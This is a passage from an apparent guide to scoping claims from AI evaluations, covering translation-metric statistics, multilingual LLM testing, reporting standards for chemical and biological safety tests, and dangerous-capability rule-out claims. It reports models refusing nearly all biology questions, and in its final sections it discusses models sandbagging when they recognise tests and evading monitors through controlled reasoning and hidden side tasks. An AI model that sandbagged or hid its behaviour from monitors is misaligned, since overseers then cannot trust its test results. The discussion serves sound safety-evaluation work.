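3. Don't compare copied scores unless a tool such as SacreBLEU guarantees that they are comparable.
4. To show that a method is better, train, tune and test all the systems on the same data, prepared in the same way.

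By this measure, evaluation got worse over the decade. A paper could earn a point even if only one of its comparisons met the standard, but it got no credit for a significance test that it didn't mention. A paper could also score four out of four while using a few language pairs to claim that it had improved translation in general. The audit acknowledges that papers regularly made such claims from the same few pairs.

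### Significance, power and effect size

It's easy to confuse significance, which is whether chance could easily explain a difference, with effect size, which is how big the difference is. Marie and colleagues took a system's Japanese-to-English output and replaced one sentence with a single word repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a huge effect, but the difference wasn't significant because it all came from one sentence.

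When a test is very large, a lead can be statistically significant but too small for readers to notice. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of systems on samples of increasing size. The average gap between their scores hardly changed, but the p-value (how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large) kept falling.

To find out what people do notice, the team used 6,530 pairs of systems that human raters had compared. For each metric, they estimated how large a lead has to be before people usually agree about which system is better:

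| Metric | People agree 70% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 points | 2.34 | Never |
| chrF | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

These are averages over many kinds of comparison. When one system was an improved version of the other, people agreed with a 2-point BLEU lead about 90 percent of the time. When different teams had built the systems, they agreed only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Almost none of the systems were large language models, so the exact thresholds may be out of date, but the advice to report the size of a difference and what it means to people still holds.

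Power is the chance that a test will find a significant difference when there really is one of a given size. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, calculated it for the test WMT used. Their effect size is how often a translation from the weaker system beats one from the stronger, so 50 percent would mean no difference:

| Distinct items rated | Weaker system wins 40% | 44% | 47% |
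|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 44% power | 19% | 8% |
| 385 | 99.8% | 82% | 30% |
| 1,485 | 100% | 100% | 81% |

Researchers conventionally aim for at least 80 percent statistical power. Rating 1,485 items is enough to separate two fairly similar systems, but with 55 items researchers would usually miss even a substantial difference. Läubli and his co-authors tested the Microsoft parity claim on 55 documents. However, low power is mainly a reason to distrust a tie, and they found a significant difference.

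Graham and colleagues then showed how a tie can arise. They had crowd workers rate the agency's translation and Combo-6's, using only articles originally written in Chinese. When workers rated about 900 distinct sentences in context, the agency averaged 80.3 and Combo-6 76.5, a significant difference. The workers also rated just over 100 whole documents, and there the agency's lead of 78.9 to 76.0 wasn't significant. An evaluator who had collected only the document ratings could have announced human parity.

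The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct translations rated as well as the number of ratings, because the hundreds of ratings behind the original parity claim covered very few sentences. Automatic scores need large samples too. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a test of 2,000 sentences has about a 75 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference in BLEU.

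A tester who can't afford more ratings can update the ranking as ratings come in and give more of the remaining ones to the systems near the top. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) found that this separated the best systems better than an equal split did in simulations with WMT data. Lower-ranked systems then get fewer ratings, so the report should state how many ratings each system received.

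### An example: 24 successes in 30 tasks

Suppose an AI agent completes 24 of 30 tasks. The observed success rate is 80 percent, but another 30 tasks of the same kind would probably give a different figure. One good formula for a 95 percent confidence interval is Wilson's:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.8, *n* is 30, and *z* is 1.96, the value for 95 percent confidence. The interval is (0.864 ± 0.157) / 1.128, or about 63 to 90 percent, so the agent may fail anywhere from about a tenth to more than a third of such tasks. The tester would need roughly 250 tasks to narrow the interval to about 5 points either way.

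Thirty tasks are also too few for most comparisons. If the first agent completes 24 tasks and a rival completes 29 of the same 30, the rival at best succeeds on five tasks that the first agent failed and fails none that it completed. If the two agents were equally good, all five differences would favor the same agent about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. The rival would have to complete all 30 tasks for the difference to be significant.

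Running the agent ten times on each of the 30 tasks would give 300 results, but the extra runs would show how reliably it does these tasks and reveal much less about how it does others. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" beyond that set. According to a summary by Future Ethics, they object that evaluators confuse the two and often calculate the interval for the wrong one. They recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which NIST tested on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

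The Wilson interval applies only if the tester drew the 30 tasks at random.

### Five recommendations for language models

Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, apply these lessons to language models that work in many languages. They recommend that evaluators:

1. Write prompts in the language they are testing. If they have to translate prompts, they should check the translations and report their quality.
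2. Test for significance, estimate power, and ask whether the difference is large enough to matter.
3. Report results for each language and task alongside any average, and consider which languages each model supports.
4. Examine how the models' answers differ.
5. Publish the exact prompts, the code, the models' answers and the scores, with version numbers.

The team works at Cohere and Google, and its experiments include models from both. To test how translating prompts affects results, it translated 250 prompts in five languages into another language and back, then had GPT-4o judge the answers of Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. With the original prompts, Aya's wins exceeded its losses by 18 percentage points. Translation increased that lead by an average of 2 to 14 points, depending on the translator. The increase was largest when the translator was Aya Expanse 32B, a larger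 model from the same family as Aya 8B. The team suggests that Aya 8B did better on translated prompts because it was trained on more translated text.

Another experiment compared Aya with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages. Aya led by 49 points on average, but it lost by 21 in English and won by 93 in Hebrew. A few Hebrew prompts were enough for a significant result, while 300 Chinese prompts were not. Most of the benchmarks that Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed have fewer than 500 prompts per language, so many published comparisons are probably too small.

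Testing 23 languages also raises the risk of false positives. If two models were equally good in all of them and the results were independent, there would be a 69 percent chance of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5 percent level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5 percent by the number of tests, so the difference in each language would have to be significant at about the 0.2 percent level.

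Breaking down the results by prompt length and category showed that Qwen did better on long prompts, mathematics and puzzles, while Aya did better on short prompts and in every other category. For someone choosing a model to help with mathematics homework, the mathematics results are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking.

Averages can hide a change in the ranking too. The team re-analyzed a public leaderboard of models tested in European languages on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. It grouped the languages by number of native speakers:

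| Model | Overall average | Average, over 50 million speakers | Average, under 10 million | MMLU only, under 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 4th |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2nd | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |
| Mistral-Nemo-Base | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Qwen2 had the highest average in every group because it did so well at mathematics. But for knowledge questions in languages such as Estonian and Slovak, the model ranked third overall was the best choice. Mixtral beat Qwen2 on MMLU in every group but came second overall. These rankings are all correct, but they support different claims, and readers can't tell from the phrase "the best multilingual model" which claim is meant.

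To show why exact prompts matter, the researchers gave three models German multiple-choice questions with three versions of the instructions:

| Instructions | Aya Expanse 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 46.0% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| Wording 2 | 48.9% | 48.2% | 49.6% |
| Wording 3 | 42.4% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

Llama came first with one wording, Gemma came first with another, and the two models tied with the third wording. The percentages are consistent with a test of 139 questions, which would mean that Llama led by three questions with the first wording. The example supports the advice about significance at least as well as the advice about prompts.

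Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks such as chat are more ambiguous than translation, so some methods of translation evaluation may not carry over. Scoring is particularly weak, since the four LLM judges they checked agreed only slightly with people's votes in 18 languages (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.20 and 0.28). GPT-4o, the best of the four, also judged several of the experiments. Because it agreed only slightly with people, those experiments are weaker evidence about which model people would prefer, but they still show that reported results change with the prompts and the sample, which is enough to justify the recommendations.

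### Reporting standards for safety tests

AI developers publish model reports (also called system cards) with the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting these. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

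- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test is about, which results would suggest or rule out a worrying capability, and a sample question
- **Construction and scoring:** the number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, any active safeguards, and what the testers did to bring out the model's best performance
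- **Performance:** typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, notable disagreements, and how long staff had to consider the results before release

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so at most 23 normally apply to one test. Much of the list would be familiar to a translation researcher, and the main addition is the link between a test and a decision. A translation ranking rarely determines whether a company can release a product, but a safety test may, so readers need to know what result would have stopped the release and whether anyone had time to act on the result.

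In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight, but no single test came close to that. The best-reported test at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria in OpenAI's report, 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's. None of the reports included a sample question, a full description of the elicitation, or an account of what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

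One of the audit's examples closely resembles the confusion over BLEU. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. A reader who saw only the test's name and the first pair of scores would have missed the improvement.

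Google compared Gemini with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other studies, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic's report gave no sample question from a private test of bioweapons knowledge, so readers couldn't tell whether the test measured recall or planning. The test had only 33 questions, so its scores are about as uncertain as the agent's 24 out of 30.

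All three auditors had helped to write STREAM, and they say others might score some items differently, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports came out before the standard did, so the audit provides a baseline for measuring compliance but can't show whether developers have followed STREAM since. The auditors chose companies that were already among the most open, so the rest of the industry would probably have scored lower.

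Official guidance is less detailed about what to report. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 of voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, state what they have left out, document every change to the test, and check automatic scores against human judgement. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is where evaluators are most likely to overstate them.

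The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader requirement. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. A developer could use STREAM's list to supply some of the evidence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft published in November, covers how to measure how much AI helps people carry out a task and is open for comment until 22 February.

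A developer can follow any of these checklists and still run a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades the reporting, not the test or the conclusions. STREAM is useful because it lets readers find a test's faults.

### When details are secret or dangerous

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Later models may learn the answers to published test questions, and a detailed account of a weapons-related test could help someone build a weapon. Developers can still report the number of questions, the scoring method, the model version and the confidence interval, because these usually reveal no answers or dangerous knowledge.

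Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question with sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, blacked out. One question reveals little of the test but shows readers what kind of ability it measures. When details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for elicitation methods that a company wants to keep from competitors. Readers then have to trust the independent body, so it should state what it saw and what it checked.

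Another option is for a third party to hold the test questions. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, using common metrics and scoring. The programme is starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Withholding the models' answers makes it harder for others to check the results. Graham and colleagues could re-rate the 2018 translations only because Microsoft had released them. Translation testers can publish everything after a test and collect new texts for the next one, but answers that reveal dangerous weapons knowledge remain dangerous after the test, so independent reviewers need private access to the answers.

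### A one-page template

This template follows the six parts of a claim. The example is invented, but uses the result of 24 out of 30:

| Part of the claim | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and setup | Exact version, prompts, tools, safeguards, attempts, time and cost; how many versions or prompts the team tried | Agent A, version 2.1, with a code editor and no internet access; one attempt of up to two hours; no other versions tried; prompts attached |
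| Task | What the system has to do, with a sample item | Fix a reported fault in a program; one fault attached |
| Range of inputs | Where the items came from, how the team chose them, how many are distinct, whether they could have leaked, and what they leave out | 30 faults drawn at random from 900 in five Python projects, all reported after the model's training ended; no other programming languages |
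| Measure | Who or what scored the output, how far scorers agreed, the result with its interval, and results by group | Two maintainers reviewed each fix without knowing who wrote it and agreed on 27; they accepted 24 of 30 (95 percent interval 63 to 90 percent); results by project attached |
| Comparison or threshold | The people or systems compared and their conditions, or the pass mark and when the team set it | A success rate above 50 percent, set before the test; no human comparison |
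| Strength | "Can", "usually does", "always does" or "cannot", and the result that would have changed it | "Usually does"; with 20 or fewer successes, the interval would have included 50 percent and the team would have dropped the claim |

Below the table, the team should list anything it has withheld, explain why, and say who has checked it. It can then use the rows to write the claim: "In one attempt of up to two hours, Agent A usually fixes reported faults in these five Python projects to a standard their maintainers accept." If the team can't fill in a row, it should say so next to the claim.

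## Scoping a dangerous-capability claim

The testers of the imaginary Agent A could let it try to fix 30 real faults drawn at random, but nobody can test that way whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers and governments also want to know whether a model is safe to release, so the claim they most need is usually a negative one, that the model can't do something dangerous. Translation researchers have had little practice with negative claims since ALPAC.

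### Can, uplift and cannot

People who discuss dangerous capabilities tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a model can do something harmful. The second is that it increases what a given kind of person can do, which researchers call *uplift*. The third is that it can't do the harmful thing at all. This is a *rule-out claim*, which says that a system lacks a capability or has too little of it to matter.

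One properly checked success proves that a model can do a dangerous task in the setup used, but failed tests don't prove that it can't. Testing for uplift, meaning how much the model helps people do the task, also requires a comparison group of similar people who work without it.

A developer who shows that a model fails at a task when it works by itself hasn't yet ruled out uplift, because the model can still give a person a great deal of help, say by spotting the mistake that has held up a chemist for a month. A model can also be capable of a task without giving anyone uplift, for instance if free software already does it.

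### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) contains a good example of a "can" claim. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, was a proposed method for signing digital messages, meant to resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher, had found a much faster attack.

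Anthropic gives most of the details needed to scope this claim. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked together, with mathematical software and access to published papers. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million.

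Anthropic also states the limits. Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack, the method doesn't affect other schemes of the same family, and nobody was using HAWK yet. The company released code that runs the attack, so others could check it. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

Anthropic's article ends with the broader claim that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". The evidence for this is weaker, because Anthropic describes a handful of successes but doesn't say how many schemes the model found nothing in, and no experts worked on the same problems with the same time and budget. One success is enough to show that the model can find a serious flaw in a reviewed scheme, but a claim about expert-level research needs results from a sample of schemes and a comparison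 with human experts.

HAWK also doesn't measure uplift. That would require giving similar researchers a week and $100,000 without the model. They would probably find nothing, since the reviewers missed the flaw for two years, but this is an inference from different people working under different conditions.

### A randomised trial with novices

A suitable trial in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. From June to August 2025, participants did tasks in a physical laboratory that together modelled a virology workflow. The team registered its plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

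The main outcome was the share of people who completed the workflow, which did not differ significantly between those with language models (5.2 percent, 4 of 77) and those without (6.6 percent, 5 of 76). The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap, in cell culture, was just short of significance, with 68.8 percent succeeding with language models and 55.3 percent without. Pooling the tasks, the team estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

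Concluding that language models give novices no uplift would repeat the mistake in the 2018 parity claim, which treated the lack of a significant difference as equality. By a rough calculation, the completion figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 6, and a gain of 6 would nearly double the rate. So few people finished in either group that the trial had little chance of detecting even a gain that large. The trial does show that most novices could not complete this work with the models of mid-2025, which is useful to know because those models already did very well on written virology questions.

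The models in the trial were more than a year old by autumn 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strict safeguards (in a reply quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei's phrase leaves out who took part and how large the effect was, so it can't replace a trial with published numbers, but it's still a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to the models of 2026.

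An uplift claim also has to specify which users the model helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests in which the model made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. Such a model may therefore help experts more than beginners, but it may also help beginners more, because experts have less to learn. A trial with only novices can't show which group benefits more.

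### What 60 failures rule out

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 60 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

which drops to 5 percent when *p* is 4.9 percent. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model succeeds less than about 5 percent of the time. There is a shortcut called the *rule of three*: after *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. The earlier figure for 300 flawless documents comes from the same calculation.

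The bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tester drew the tasks at random from the ones the claim covers. Sixty attempts are often 12 tasks run five times each. If the model fails every run, the tester has still sampled only 12 tasks, and the model may be able to solve up to 22 percent of such tasks within five runs.

Even a correct bound may not be reassuring. A success rate of 1 percent would pass this test easily, but someone who can try 100 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes about 300 failures, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Low success rates matter more when attempts are easy to repeat. A computer program can repeat an attempt for a few dollars, while a failed laboratory procedure may use up weeks of work and materials that are hard to replace.

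The bound also holds only for the setup in the test. If a model gets each step of a five-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, of the time. A tester who runs the task 60 times would see no successes about one time in seven. If a user then gives the model better tools, so that each step works 80 percent of the time, the success rate rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The tester calculated the bound correctly, but it applies only to the model with the old tools.

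A user can also choose the easiest way to do something. Suppose there are ten routes to the same harmful result, and the tester tries each six times. If nine never work and one works 30 percent of the time, the average success rate is 3 percent, which is under the bound, and there is about a 12 percent chance that all 60 attempts will fail. But an attacker who finds the working route will succeed 30 percent of the time. An average over dangerous tasks can therefore hide a strength that attackers will look for. This matters more than it did at WMT, where an average could hide a system's weakness in one kind of text but most users would lose little by it.

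### Elicitation

Testers can narrow this gap with better elicitation, which means trying as hard as a capable user would. Anthropic's July article shows how much this can matter. A second researcher asked Claude to improve on the best known attacks against weakened forms of AES, the most widely used cipher. Claude found nothing and concluded that no easy improvements were left, because so many experts had already studied AES.

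That excuse is plausible, and a tester might have accepted it and written "cannot". The researcher instead replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a good deal of prompting. After a few more messages and several days of work, in which the model wrote about a billion tokens (short pieces of text), it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds. The attack is far from practical, and full AES is unaffected. The same model that had failed at first succeeded after the researcher changed the instructions and let it work for longer.

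(Two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the AES result was right. A single success proves "can" only after somebody has checked that it was a success.)

Elicitation can also fall short for mundane reasons, such as faulty software. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), teams testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 reported significant trouble with the software they used to reach the model. Anthropic rightly notes that the model didn't necessarily cause these problems, but this makes low scores harder to interpret, because a determined user would fix the software.

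Safeguards can also lower scores. A model that refuses a dangerous question fails the test even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic therefore uses a "helpful-only" version, without the safety training that leads to refusals, for many of its biology tests, but even that version sometimes refused or underperformed.

A rule-out test also has to be hard enough to set an upper limit on a model's abilities. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR reported that it could not set a limit with these tasks. Although a saturated translation test still shows that the best systems do well on it, a developer whose rule-out test is saturated loses its evidence that the model lacks the capability.

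METR relied instead on other evidence, including trends across earlier models, and judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Similarly, METR (2026) was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. This wording suits claims that no test can settle, because it shows that METR is making a judgement.

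### Which mistake costs more?

The history of machine translation is mostly a lesson in not overstating competence. For dangerous capabilities, there is a strong case that understating competence is worse. That case rests on three premises, some more secure than others.

One premise is that wrongly claiming a model lacks a dangerous capability does more harm than wrongly claiming it has one. A developer who wrongly rules out help with biological weapons may release the model without safeguards, and most of the people harmed will never have used it. That harm requires an attacker who would use the help, and Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. It also requires the model to supply something the attacker lacked. If the real obstacle is getting materials, a model that is good at planning helps the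 attacker less than its test scores suggest. So the premise is plausible for catastrophic weapons and much weaker for ordinary computer crime.

Another, the firmest of the three, is that the harm from a wrong "cannot" is harder to undo. Developers can loosen safeguards quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and had cut the blocks by about 85 percent by August. But nobody can undo an epidemic, and a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't take them back.

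The argument also assumes that caution does little harm, which is its weakest point. While Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions, it was of no use to people working on vaccines. Caution can even reduce security: the flaw in HAWK was found before anyone relied on the scheme only because a model was allowed to look for it. And if developers keep announcing dangers that don't appear, people will stop listening to their warnings.

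Some arithmetic shows how the premises combine. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the capability, *H* the harm of releasing it without safeguards if it does, and *C* the cost of needless safeguards if it doesn't. Safeguards are worth having when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

If *H* is 50 times *C*, the developer should add the safeguards whenever *q* is above about 2 percent. Even a developer who is 90 percent sure that the model is harmless should add them.

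But it shouldn't announce that the model is dangerous, because it is 90 percent sure of the opposite. The difference in consequences is a reason to act early, but it isn't evidence that the capability exists, and a claim should report what its author believes. OpenAI disclosed both its decision and the state of its evidence in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help in the way the High threshold describes.

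### The wording in autumn 2026

Developers' recent conclusions include nearly every kind of claim. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The September card for Mythos 5.1 covers both thresholds, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later that month, adds a cyber conclusion. OpenAI's wording comes from *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* and from its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published about a month later.

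| Model | Subject | Wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Known weapons | "may cross the CB-1 threshold" | Possible uplift |
| Mythos 5.1 | New weapons | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Rule-out |
| Opus 5.5 | Cyber | "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" | No evidence found |
| Astra, before release | Cyber | "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Failed rule-out |
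| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | "can find previously unknown security flaws" | Can |

OpenAI's final claim is well scoped because it specifies "the right tools and access", many well-protected systems, and no person guiding each step. Publishing the earlier "cannot rule out" claim was also sensible, since outsiders could learn from it that OpenAI no longer had enough evidence of safety, even though the evidence of danger was still incomplete.

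"No indication" is a weaker claim than "cannot", and its value as evidence depends on how hard anyone looked. The claim also needs a definition of "novel offensive capabilities". An older Anthropic model found a new attack on HAWK two months before the Opus 5.5 card, and a reader may reasonably ask whether that would count.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind described the biology information from Gemini 3 Pro as accurate and occasionally usable, but generally not novel or complete enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. Because this conclusion is limited to those attackers, it leaves open how much the model would help attackers with more resources.

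The strength of a claim can vary even within one document. In the body of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing. In the summary, it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". For CB-2, the summary is more cautious than the body. Anthropic expresses "some uncertainty" in the summary, but writes without qualification in the body that the model "does not cross" the threshold. In an outside review of the CB-2 evidence, MCNAIR words the claim more strongly still, describing Anthropic as having concluded that the model was "unable" to replace the experts.

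The CB-2 conclusion has all six parts, although a reader has to collect them from several pages:

| Part of the claim | The CB-2 conclusion for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| System and setup | Human testers mostly used an earlier helpful-only version, with extended reasoning, web search and research tools; the automated CB-2 tests used the final version |
| Task | Replacing a scarce specialist in developing and deploying a new chemical or biological weapon |
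| Range of inputs | Scenarios that experts worked through with the model, a 16-hour exercise on a crop disease, and two automated tasks on biological sequences |
| Measure | Experts' ratings of uplift (0 to 4) and feasibility (0 to 3), graders' scores for the exercise, and scores on the automated tasks |
| Comparison or threshold | One of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Strength | "Does not", with some uncertainty |

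The first row took some work to fill in because Anthropic also writes in its overview that all these evaluations ran on the final version. A claim that fits the table would be: "In tests up to September 2026, no expert rated Claude Mythos 5.1's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's, and Anthropic judges that the model probably could not replace one."

The STREAM reporting standard also asks developers to state what result would have changed their verdict. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody can tell how high the numbers would have to go. In the Mythos 5.2 card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can always point to whichever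 measure is still low.

A numerical threshold still needs a margin. In its September card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 doesn't reach the company's threshold for automated research, partly because AI hasn't caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, so the estimate doesn't rule out a factor of 2. Looking back at the July models, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

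### Tests that stand in for the real task

A tester can check whether a system can translate a patent by giving it one. To test for weapons capabilities, testers have to use proxies, which are safer tasks that need some of the same skills. They must then infer the system's capability from its performance on each proxy, a step translation testers never had to take, and they may overestimate or underestimate it.

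On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while the experts who had taken it averaged 0.221. When biology experts worked with the model on full scenarios, their median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Answering questions is evidently only part of a virologist's job, so the test score alone doesn't show that the model is better than experts at virology. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test of DNA design because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

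Proxy tests that involve people are closer to the real task, but they are small. The comparison of Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor used only three chemistry experts, whereas Carroll's translation experiment had 36 raters. Two of the three experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it a 0.

The crop disease exercise avoids dangerous subject matter altogether. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. This suggests that the model closed much of the gap in expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it that way, so their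 answers don't measure uplift.

A model may do badly on a proxy task because the proxy was the wrong one, so failure on a difficult proxy doesn't prove safety, though it is often taken as proof. The most reliable evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability is failure on a task that needs the same skills and is clearly easier, because a model that can't do the easier task is unlikely to manage the dangerous one. Success on the easier task is only weak evidence that the model can do the dangerous one.

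### Models that recognise tests

A translation system cannot deliberately underperform at WMT. It is the developers who game metrics, knowingly or not. A recent language model, however, may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. It could refuse tasks it would otherwise perform, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, which is known as sandbagging.

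The rule of three treats 60 failures as 60 independent pieces of evidence. It doesn't apply if the model is deliberately underperforming, because the failures then all have the same cause, and another 3,000 would add nothing. Testers have to look for other evidence, such as whether the helpful-only version does better, what the model's written reasoning or internal activity contains, and how the model behaves in real use.

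Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common, and models' covert abilities stronger, than the company believes. In the September card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but also that the model is among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. A model with those skills would be harder to catch, so the monitoring result is weaker evidence that the model did not sandbag.

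Real use is a helpful check because it is large and varied, and nobody designed it as a test. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. But this evidence covers only uses that the safeguards allowed and incidents that somebody noticed. It is also unavailable when it is most needed, which is when a developer decides whether to release the model.

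### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm was unlikely to result from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the August report, and METR calls the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR's conclusions didn't change during the company's review of the text.

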